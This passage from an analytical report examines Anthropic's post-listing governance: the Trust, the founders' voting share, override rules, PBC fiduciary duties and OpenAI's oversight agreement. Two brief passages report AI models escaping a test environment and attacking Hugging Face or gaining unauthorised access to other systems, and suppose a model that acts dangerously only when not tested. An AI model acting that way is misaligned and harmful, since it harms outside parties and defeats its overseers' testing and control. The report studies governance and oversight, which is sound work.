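However, the stockholder override leaves out Amazon and Google, the two investors who most resemble Microsoft in 2023. Both own large stakes, rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models to their own customers. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121.3 billion with Google over the coming years, regardless of how much it uses. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Amazon or Google strongly opposed a decision by the Trust directors, it could put commercial pressure on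 the company even though it could not vote against the decision. Giving them votes would be unattractive because they sell competing AI models.

The speed of an override could also be a problem. Microsoft publicly offered Altman a job within three days of his dismissal. If an override takes weeks to organise, investors who fear an immediate collapse will probably use whatever private pressure they have in the meantime. A very fast vote would reassure them but leave the trustees little time to explain themselves to undecided stockholders.

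The override is also a drastic way to object to a single decision. Anthropic could add a milder step by letting holders of, say, a third of the voting stock require the trustees to explain in writing why they elected or removed a director. OpenAI's board lost much of its support because it would not give its reasons, and a duty to answer might settle some disputes before anyone tried to abolish the Trust. Complaints would take up the trustees' time, and investors could use the procedure to harass them, so the rules should limit how often stockholders can invoke it. Even so, having to explain a decision would reduce the Trust's independence much less than facing a vote on its survival.

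## How the founders' share changes the balance of control

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, investors and founders probably had to act together to end the Trust. The listing gave the founders a new share that carries a majority of the general stockholder vote, which makes outside investors much less of a threat to the Trust and the founders more of one.

Anthropic (2026) set its listing price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, the day the US securities regulator declared the registration effective, and the sale closed two days later. Buyers paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares. Those shares carry about 6% of the general vote, based on the rough share counts used for the earlier override.

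### How the founders' share works

Only two of Anthropic's five share classes, Class A and Class N, have economic value. Class N carries no general votes, and several of the business partners that own it are also suppliers. Google invested about $10 billion when the listing closed, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, invested about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The other three classes exist only to allocate votes. One of them, Class F, consists of a single share, the founders' share, which Founder LLC owns.

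Founder LLC starts with seven members: the Amodei siblings, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder." The seven are therefore a group that Anthropic defined, and they don't include everyone who helped to start the company.

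The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so its votes increase in proportion to those of Class A stockholders. This would happen if Anthropic issued more Class A shares, or if Amazon sold its Class N shares and they turned into Class A. The new votes would dilute existing Class A stockholders but not the founders.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with perhaps ten votes each, but that control shrinks as the company issues stock or they sell. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, could in principle sell most of their ordinary shares and still hold a voting majority. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the arrangement to that of the data company Palantir, where a special class of stock also protects three founders from dilution.

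The founders probably have more than 50.1%. They also own ordinary shares, and the rough counts suggest these add nearly nine percentage points if they are Class A. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that Rijo describes as irrevocable. The founders would win even if every other stockholder voted against them.

A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the founders' share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as those of the Class A stockholders. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a merger, while Class A stockholders favour it by 70% to 30%. The founders' share would also split 70 to 30, and the merger would pass.

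If the founders split, investors therefore decide. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private, and it avoids the kind of deadlock that could have stopped OpenAI's board of six from acting. But it could also give the public a great deal of influence over Anthropic on the questions that divide its founders, who know the company best. Because there are seven founders, though, they can tie only if somebody abstains.

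### Two kinds of control

The founders' 50.1% does not give them control of the board, because they cannot use it to elect or remove the Trust directors. The Trust has no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. Popular AI warns against adding the founders' share to the Trust's power as though both were percentages of the same vote.

| Decision | Who has the final say |
|---|---|
| Election and removal of the Trust directors | The Trust |
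| Election of the other directors | The founders, if a majority of them agree |
| Choice of chief executive | The board |
| A merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation | Generally both the board and the stockholders, so the founders can block it |
| Day-to-day management | The executives, under the board's oversight |

In the fourth row, each side has something close to a veto over a sale of Anthropic. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, so the founders and a full set of Trust directors could each stop the other from selling the company.

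The founders have more power than the trustees over everyday matters. According to Popular AI, the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The founders already hold several of the jobs that do, including chief executive and president, so they help decide which models Anthropic builds and what the directors hear about them. The founders' share adds formal votes to the influence they had as managers.

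The founders' share also lets them fill the board seat that investors used to fill, whose holder did not depend on the founders or the trustees for the position. If a Trust seat is vacant, as one was for months in 2026, the board could be split evenly between three directors chosen by the founders and three chosen by the Trust.

Together, the Trust and the founders can elect the whole board. Nasdaq normally treats a company as "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies may skip rules that protect outside investors by requiring a majority of independent directors and independent committees for nominations and executive pay. The rationale for these exemptions is that a controller usually owns a large part of the company and so will look after its value. That rationale fits the trustees badly because they own none of Anthropic. It fits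 the founders better, although their voting power far exceeds their ownership stake.

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's design to those of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times. The Times is the closest match for the Trust, because a family trust elects most of its directors and public shareholders elect the rest. The founders' share is more like Zuckerberg's position at Meta, where special shares give him a majority of the votes. Few companies have had both arrangements at once, with different people holding each kind of power.

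### The new way to override the Trust

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employee shares seem to exist partly for this purpose. Anthropic limits their votes to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The override rule is probably in the trust agreement, since loops found no override in the certificate that was in force before the listing. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October 2026 as an exhibit to the S-1.

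If Mowshowitz is right, the founders have exchanged one necessary partner for another.

| Group | Before the listing | After the listing, on Mowshowitz's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Together, could probably block an override | Can override the Trust with the employees |
| Outside investors | An override needed the support of many of them | The founders do not need their support |
| Employees | Voted only if they owned voting stock | Have a say as a group |
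| Trustees | No vote | No vote |

The earlier rule required either 85% of all general votes or separate majorities of the founders and two groups of investors. If Anthropic had kept the 85% route and counted the founders' share, the founders would have started with 50.1% and needed another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Outside investors could have stopped the founders from ending the Trust by withholding their support. With at most 49.9% of general votes, they could not have ended it themselves under any rule that required a majority of those votes.

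The change makes the Trust safer in one kind of dispute, where investors oppose both the founders and the trustees. If large funds want Anthropic to release a model quickly, and the founders and trustees want to wait, the funds can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot vote to abolish the Trust. A rival could not abolish it either, even by buying every share on the market.

The Trust has lost a possible ally in another sort of dispute. If the founders wanted to stake most of Anthropic's money on a risky new system, the Trust directors might object because the system could be dangerous, and investors might object because it could bankrupt the company. Under the old rules, the founders would have needed those investors' support to end the Trust, but now they would need the support of people who work for them.

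Whether employees would be a real check depends partly on how large a majority they need, but OpenAI's experience suggests that even a high threshold could fail. At least 85% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so a rule requiring 85% of employees to agree would not have protected that board.

Anthropic's staff might act more independently, because they know more about the company's models than most investors do and can better judge whether a safety warning is serious. If the founders tried to abolish the Trust to release a dangerous model, investors could be misled about the test results, but the staff who had tested the model would know them and might refuse to help.

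But the founders run the company that hires, promotes and dismisses the voters. Employees who own stock also lose money when a release is delayed. And according to Rijo, employees lose their voting shares if they go to work for a rival, so a researcher who leaves for a competitor because Anthropic seems careless can no longer vote. Over time, this could make the remaining voters friendlier to management than current and former employees as a whole.

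The same rule gives staff a reason to use their votes rather than threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did, because anyone who left to join a rival could no longer vote on the Trust. That incentive is sensible if the aim is to settle disputes inside the company.

A secret ballot would show more reliably whether employees consent. OpenAI's staff signed a letter that their managers could read, and nobody knows how many would have supported it anonymously. Anthropic could also give the trustees a few weeks to make their case to employees before any vote. Delay can do harm when a company may be collapsing, but abolishing the Trust would rarely be urgent, and the founders could settle many urgent disputes by persuading the board.

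This doesn't mean that the founders plan to use the override, and they created the Trust voluntarily. But the override can influence trustees even if nobody threatens to use it. A trustee choosing between a director whom Dario Amodei likes and one who would question him harder knows that Amodei and his colleagues hold half of the power to end the Trust. Before the listing, the trustees had to worry about investors and founders uniting against them, but now they have most to fear from the managers whom their directors supervise.

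### Why Anthropic wanted founder control

In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. The Information had earlier reported the more practical aim of helping to insulate the founders from pressure by outside stockholders.

Without the special share, the seven founders would have had little protection from being outvoted. Their ordinary shares would have given them well under a fifth of the general vote, and less as Anthropic issued more stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* similarly notes that their combined stake would have given them a limited voice once the company had public stockholders.

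The Trust alone could not have filled this gap, because it elects most of the directors but has no say in general stockholder votes. A group of impatient funds could have taken the remaining seats, voted down anything the board put to stockholders and, with enough support, tried to override the Trust. The founders' share blocks these moves. Anthropic's case is strong on this point, because a company that says it may hold back a profitable product should not depend on the patience of whoever owns its stock that year.

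The case for choosing the founders to hold those votes is weaker. They understand the technology and chose the mission, so they may well be better stewards than a pension fund. But each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic argued in 2023 that directors favour stockholders partly because they often own stock themselves, and it chose trustees with no equity for that reason. By the same argument, the founders are poor judges of whether the Trust should survive a dispute over profits.

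Anthropic could have given the 50.1% to the Trust instead. That would have removed the conflict of interest, but it would also have given almost all the formal power over the company to at most five people, who choose their own successors and have struggled to fill their seats. Splitting the power is a reasonable response to that risk. A better split would have given the founders the general votes but no special part in ending the Trust, or would have required a majority of outside Class A stockholders to also agree before the Trust could end. Either version would still have protected Anthropic from a hostile buyer.

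### Objections to founder control

The most obvious complaint for investors is that they get very little influence for their money. The Reuters reporters concluded that Class A stockholders may have little practical say under the new structure. A stockholder who thinks the founders are mismanaging Anthropic can sell, or perhaps sue, but cannot expect to win a vote unless the founders disagree with one another.

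A related objection is that the founders bear only a small part of the loss if they make a mistake. They own nearly 13% of the company, on the same rough counts, so a mistake that destroys $100 of its value costs them about $13 and everyone else $87. Any controlling group with a minority stake has this problem. It gets worse if the founders sell shares, because their votes stay the same while their part of the loss falls.

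Investors had a chance to refuse the founders' control. The Information reported that Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve it, and those who bought in November could read the terms first. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7% above the offer price, according to Zinner, so the structure did not deter buyers. Their willingness to buy is weaker evidence that the structure is good, since there are few leading AI companies to invest in and buyers may accept terms they dislike.

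Investors may also have misjudged what they were agreeing to. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he's right, the founders could prove readier to give up profits than the S-1 led stockholders to expect, and could outvote them if they objected. Fried and Reiter feared this outcome from guardians whom investors cannot remove, but here the guardians would include the managers.

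The public has a different complaint, because it never agreed to any arrangement. Popular AI accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group. Stokel-Walker asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The directors elected by the Trust can, if they have enough votes on the board, but the founders and employees could then respond by changing the Trust.

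Scholars have so far treated the design mostly as a test. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed it with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. In 2023, Morley and colleagues called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and defended the override as a protection for stockholders that would become harder to use. The listing has removed most of that protection for stockholders outside the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, it has not clearly made the override harder for insiders to use.

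### When founders leave

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic "indefinitely", but he also reads the filing to mean that the Trust will run the company once enough of them have gone.

The number of founders who must leave before the share lapses makes a large difference. A majority of seven founders is four people. If only three remained, two of them could direct more than half of the general vote. If the share lapsed only after there had been fewer than three founders for 90 days, five would have to leave first. That could take decades, and for some of that time two people might have the power that Anthropic described as belonging to seven. A higher minimum, perhaps five, would keep the decision among more people but end founder control much sooner.

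The board may be able to influence the timing. If founders must work at Anthropic to count as continuing, dismissing several of them would also weaken the founders' hold on the general vote. The founders would presumably expect this and could ask the employees to help them change the Trust first.

Once the founders' share had lapsed, the Trust would still elect most of the directors, and Class A stockholders would fill the other three seats and decide the general votes. By then Anthropic's shares would probably be spread among so many owners that organising against the trustees would be hard, even if the rules allowed it. The Trust would be far more independent than it is now, but its designers would no longer be there to notice if it went wrong.

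## What directors and trustees owe, and who can enforce it

The law limits what Anthropic's directors may do in office, no matter who elects them. A court could in theory correct a bad decision that neither the trustees nor the founders want to correct. But Delaware gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) broad discretion, and the public has no right to challenge how they use it.

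### What Delaware asks of the directors

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to make it as valuable as possible for its stockholders over the long term. They can spend money on safety, but only as a means to that end. By contrast, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

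The statute does not specify how much weight each interest deserves. Anthropic gives its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which is broad enough to support opposing decisions. A director can cite "responsible" to argue for delaying a model, while a colleague who expects it to speed up medical research can cite "benefit" to argue for releasing it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its success.

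The law also protects directors who try to strike this balance. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because it rules out only decisions that almost nobody could defend.

The statute defines "disinterested" more loosely than Anthropic does when it describes its trustees, who cannot own equity in the company. Under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A founder with about $20 billion of Anthropic stock could therefore vote to release a profitable model and probably still count as disinterested, while a director who had invested in a competitor might not.

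Directors owe the public no duty that it can enforce. Under the statute, they have no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. People harmed by a dangerous model might be able to sue Anthropic under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but they could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion. The listing made the directors easier to challenge in this respect, because stockholders now need only $2 million in shares to sue, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price.

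The Trust probably cannot sue, because it owns only one share, which has no economic value and falls far short of either minimum. If the trustees think the directors have neglected the public, they can replace the Trust directors, but they cannot ask a court to enforce the balance. A charity worried about AI could qualify by buying $2 million of stock, but to sue on the company's behalf, Delaware would generally also require it to have owned stock when the directors made the decision.

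A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and standards, supplies facts based on those standards, and assesses the company's success. The law does not require the company to publish the report, produce it more often or use an outside standard, though the company's certificate or bylaws can. A board can therefore set itself easy objectives, meet them and still comply with the law.

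### One model and two opposite decisions

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should earn $1 billion a month. The company's researchers have found no dangerous behaviour, but they think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model detects their tests and behaves dangerously only outside them. They ask for three more months of testing.

A court would probably apply the same three tests whether the board heeded the warning and waited or released the model immediately. In the first case, an investment fund with $3 million of stock might sue over the lost profits. In the second, a charity with the same stake might sue the directors for putting money before humanity.

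| Test | The board waits | The board releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Were the directors informed? | They read the test results and asked what a delay would cost | They read the same results and listened to the researchers' case for waiting |
| Were they disinterested? | None of them had a stake in a competitor | None of them had a special reason to want the release, apart from owning Anthropic stock |
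| Could a sensible person have agreed? | Yes, because a disaster could hurt the public and ruin the company | Yes, because the tests found nothing and the model could do a lot of good |

Both boards would probably win. The fund would have to show that no sensible person would give up $3 billion to investigate a 5% chance of a hidden danger. The charity would have to show that no sensible person would accept that chance, which is also hard when competitors may be taking similar risks.

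Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, called the public benefit corporation (PBC) form "a flexibility, not a mandate". He told Time that, to his knowledge, nobody could sue on behalf of the public interest to make directors pursue the public purpose. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the PBC form did not make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders, and it created the Trust partly to fill that gap.

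A lawsuit would have a better chance if the directors had not informed themselves. If the researchers' warning never reached the board, and the directors released the model without asking for the test results, the charity could argue that their decision did not qualify for protection. But even a successful suit might achieve little. Under the statute, if directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. Companies can generally excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the charity might get only a court order. An order to stop the release would be useful if it came beforehand, but outsiders would rarely know about the warning in time to ask for one.

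There is now some case law on these tests. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 decision about MPower Financing, a PBC that was running short of cash and about to break the terms of its loans. A committee of independent directors accepted money from two existing lenders in a deal that could raise their share of the company's common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, relying on an old rule that directors who sell control of a company must get the best price they reasonably can.

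The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this rule does not apply to PBCs, because directors cannot both pursue only the highest price and balance other interests. It dismissed the case under the three tests. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer. In the example, the decision gives more direct support to the board that waits than to the board that releases the model, because nobody in the MPower case accused the directors of neglecting the public. The court left open whether judges should examine the balance more closely when control of a PBC changes hands.

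The PBC form probably matters more when someone offers to buy a company than when the company releases a product. An ordinary company's directors could also delay a risky model if they believed a disaster would cost stockholders more than the delay. They would have much more trouble refusing a very generous takeover offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's high bid merely because they thought he would run the site badly. If a careless competitor offered twice the market price for Anthropic, Anthropic's directors could refuse for the public's sake and say so openly.

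### What Trust directors owe

The statute applies to the whole board, so the directors the Trust elects have the same legal duties as those the founders elect. The Trust can choose people who care more about safety, but once they are on the board, they must consider stockholders' financial interests too.

OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not have to weigh investors' losses, because they owed their duty to a nonprofit with a charitable mission. When Toner told Kwon that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, she may have been wrong about the facts, but her argument made legal sense. A Trust director at Anthropic who wanted to close the company would have to consider both the mission and the loss of everything the stockholders had invested.

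How much this restrains them is disputed. Israel relied partly on these duties when he told investors that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. But Fried and Reiter write that any duties the mission's guardians have at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit.

The answer probably depends on the strength of the evidence. If tests showed that a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, Trust directors could withhold it and give up billions of dollars with little to fear from a lawsuit. If they shut down the whole company because of a vague suspicion, a court might well decide that no sensible person would have approved the decision. Israel's argument is therefore much less convincing as a reason why Trust directors could not hold back a single product than as an argument about a board that risks everything on weak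 evidence.

Directors could also treat their duties as stricter than a court would. A businessman who joins the board after decades at ordinary companies may assume he has to protect the share price, and a cautious lawyer may not correct him. The trustees could reduce this danger by making sure each new Trust director understands how much freedom the statute gives.

### What the trustees owe, and to whom

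Trustees have separate duties under trust law. In an ordinary trust, the trustee manages property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee wastes it. Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, whose trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular people.

That purpose is the same as Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, the Trust must use its powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and its public benefit purpose. The trustees are therefore supposed to consider more than safety. They could breach their duty by filling the board with directors determined to close the company, or by choosing directors who ignored safety.

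The word "must" also suggests that the trustees cannot do nothing. Somebody could argue that they fell short of this duty in 2026, when they left a board seat empty for months. The trustees would presumably reply that a rushed appointment would have been worse, and an outsider who doesn't know how hard they searched cannot say which side would win.

A purpose trust has no individual beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must. Morley and colleagues, who helped write the trust agreement, say it gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its equity for long enough, but they do not specify the percentage or the period. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, whose narrow powers exist mainly to ensure that Delaware's law and courts apply.

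These enforcers have much more reason to complain about trustees who do too much than about trustees who do too little. Stockholders would lose money, and might sue, if the trustees appointed directors who kept delaying models. But neither the company nor most of its investors would have a financial reason to object to directors who approved every release. Members of the public would have the best reason to object, but they cannot sue.

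The trustees also choose most of the board that would ordinarily decide whether the company sues them. Those directors could lose their seats if they voted for a lawsuit. Founders or early investors who care about the mission, as some probably do, might step in, but the public would then depend on the goodwill of people who profit from Anthropic's success.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

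Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, two public officials can act against its directors on behalf of its beneficiaries, who can't sue the directors themselves. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in that state.

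The attorneys general used this power when OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of its business. They objected, and after a review of about a year, they let OpenAI turn the business into a PBC on condition that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. The Foundation's power over the board comes from shares called Class N. Anthropic also has a class of shares with that name, but they are non-voting.

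| | Anthropic | OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Trust elects most of them, and the founders can elect the rest | The Foundation elects all of them |
| What directors consider on safety questions | Stockholders' money, the people affected and the public purpose | Only the mission |
| Who can stop a release besides management | The board | The board or the Foundation's safety committee |
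| Who can go to court over the mission | Stockholders, and the company in the case of the trustees' duties | Stockholders and the attorneys general |

OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all on safety and security questions, which is a much stricter rule than Anthropic's. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

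Suppose, in the earlier example, an email showed that directors had released the doubtful model mainly because they wanted the extra $3 billion. Under the rule, the email could be evidence of a breach at OpenAI. It would do little harm to Anthropic's directors, who are supposed to consider stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. That may sometimes be true, but the argument also makes it easy to present a commercial reason as a safety reason.

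It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a campaign that criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". An earlier Not For Private Gain review found that the attorneys general count everything the safety committee decides. This helps once the committee has taken up an issue, but less if nobody brings the issue to it.

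California's agreement also requires senior people from the company to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least annually, twice as often as Delaware requires of a PBC. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and disputes over the terms go to a court in San Francisco.

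### Whether the commitments work

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its power. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had resisted. But he gave few details, so it is hard to know whether the committee stopped anything managers really wanted to release.

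The most serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but decided they did not need to stop them. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

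Nobody has publicly said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members work part-time. A committee with the right to stop a release can do little if it doesn't hear about a danger that arises during testing. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so this weakness is not unique to OpenAI. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and Meta, is subject to an agreement written to let California's attorney general question it about such incidents.

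Fried doubts that the new structure has solved the old problem. He says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. Fried does not expect the current directors to act recklessly, but he thinks people should judge a structure over decades, during which less agreeable directors may replace them.

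He also thinks the attorneys general might agree to change the agreement. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, so its strength depends on what future attorneys general want.

Fried worries both that the directors could again endanger the company and that officials could let the company weaken its safety promises. A good attorney general might help with both problems. Protecting charitable assets is part of the attorney general's job, and Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at nearly $200 billion. The attorney general would therefore have a reason to oppose directors who wanted to destroy the company on weak evidence, as well as directors who ignored safety to please investors.

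Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This seems too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though it could not make the dismissal last. But the overlap between the boards supports his concern. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who did not serve on the company's board, and after ten months it had not named one.

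### Whether Anthropic should have a public enforcer

Anthropic lacks a useful safeguard, because no one without a financial interest in the company can go to court to enforce its public purpose. Anthropic could also weaken the Trust without asking any official. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees. OpenAI, by contrast, has to notify California's attorney general before the Foundation gives up control.

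State supervision is less of an advantage than it first appears. State officials already supervised OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023, but played no visible part in the five days after Altman's dismissal. Court cases and official inquiries are usually too slow for a crisis like that. Attorneys general are also politicians with many other duties and few AI specialists. California's agreement with OpenAI mentions the company's jobs and economic contribution several times and requires notice if it wants to move its headquarters out of the state. An attorney general who wants OpenAI to stay and grow may be reluctant to make it stop selling its best product.

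Governments can also enforce safety commitments without relying on a company's structure. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which covers Anthropic too, lets the state penalise large developers that break their own published safety rules. For a specific danger, such a law is probably better than a general duty to balance profit against humanity's interests, because a regulator can check whether a company ran a promised test more easily than a judge can decide how much profit it should give up for those interests.

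Still, Anthropic could strengthen its arrangement without becoming a nonprofit. The trust agreement could let an independent organisation sue if the trustees failed in a few clear duties, such as filling board seats within a fixed time or staying out of decisions in which they had a personal interest. The right would cover only these duties, so the organisation couldn't take Anthropic to court over models it disliked. It could act for the public when the trustees do too little, which is when the present enforcers have the least reason to act.

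## What the Trust is known to have done, and what outsiders can check

The public cannot sue the trustees, so it can only watch what they do and object if they do too little. To do that, the public needs information about the trustees, and the trustees need information about Anthropic to do their own job. OpenAI's board failed on both counts, because it relied on Altman and his subordinates for facts and then would not explain its decision to fire him.

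### How the trustees learn what Anthropic is doing

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions, but both examples loops gives are transfers, one of a capable model and the other of a majority of the shares. Anthropic transfers neither when it sells access to a new model through its own service. Unless the certificate lists other actions, the trustees might get no notice of a launch under this rule, even a dangerous one.

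The trustees also meet one another and Anthropic's leaders. According to Kahn, they advise those leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. An adviser can hear about a decision while managers can still change it, which is better than at OpenAI, where the board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch afterwards. But people who ask for advice usually choose the question and supply the facts. If the chief executive tells the trustees that a model passed its tests and asks whether to launch it in March or April, they may never learn that two researchers thought the tests were too easy.

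Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and releasing powerful models, has given the trustees a firmer source of information. The October 2024 version required a full assessment of some models. Before releasing one of these models, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy had to send the trustees the report on its capabilities, with any feedback from inside and outside the company. The trustees could therefore see objections as well as conclusions. However, the policy gave them no veto, the company compiled the report, and the board could change the policy after consulting them.

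According to *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, the Trust can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, though a blog post is weak evidence for such an important power. Such a review would be the trustees' best protection against a chief executive who misled them, because the reviewers would not work for him. It would help only if the trustees knew when to request it, and much would depend on who chose the reviewers and whether they could talk to staff alone.

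The Trust directors could tell the trustees more, since they attend board meetings and can question managers. But directors normally have to keep board business confidential, so they would need permission to share it. They too get most of their information from management.

Most of what the trustees know seems to start with the people their directors are supposed to supervise. The trustees are better placed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, because they have some rights to information, but they would face much the same problem if they came to doubt what they were told. If a trustee phoned a few researchers to check a story, Dario Amodei might hear about it the same day. Shah and Fontaine also run their own organisations, which limits the time they can spend on checking. Fontaine has mentioned the "Trust's team", so the trustees have some help, but the team's independence depends on who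 hires and pays it.

Anthropic could reduce this dependence cheaply by telling safety researchers that they may contact a trustee without informing a manager, and by giving the trustees a budget for one or two technical experts who report only to the trustees. Some researchers would probably use this access to reopen arguments they had lost, but that would waste much less of the trustees' time than an inquiry after a disaster.

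### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, from general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that the company invited about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to use the model only for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to secure critical software before attackers had equally capable models. The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release.

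The release is well documented, but the trustees' part in it is not. The claim comes from press reporting, not from minutes or a published letter, and "encouraged" is vague. The trustees may have persuaded reluctant executives to give up months of sales, or they may have voiced agreement with a decision the executives had already made.

The executives may have needed little persuading. Fortune compares the Mythos decision to OpenAI's initial decision in 2019 to withhold its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time, so he had seen a company hold back a model years before the Trust existed. The Mythos decision also did not set Anthropic against its most powerful partners, since Amazon and Microsoft were among those that got access.

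Anthropic announced the release on 7 April, a week before Narasimhan joined the board and gave the Trust directors a majority. So if the trustees changed the outcome, they probably did it by persuasion. That would be mildly encouraging, because it would mean Anthropic's leaders listened to advice they could have ignored. But we still wouldn't know what happens when they disagree with the advice.

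A case in which the trustees disagreed with managers and got their way would be better evidence. OpenAI has something close to this in Zico Kolter's court testimony about the delays its safety committee had requested. The Mythos story has much weaker support, so it should count for little in judging the Trust.

### The trustees' place in the Public Benefit Report

Anthropic has published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and plans to report on its public purpose every year, which is more often than Delaware requires. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that Anthropic has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

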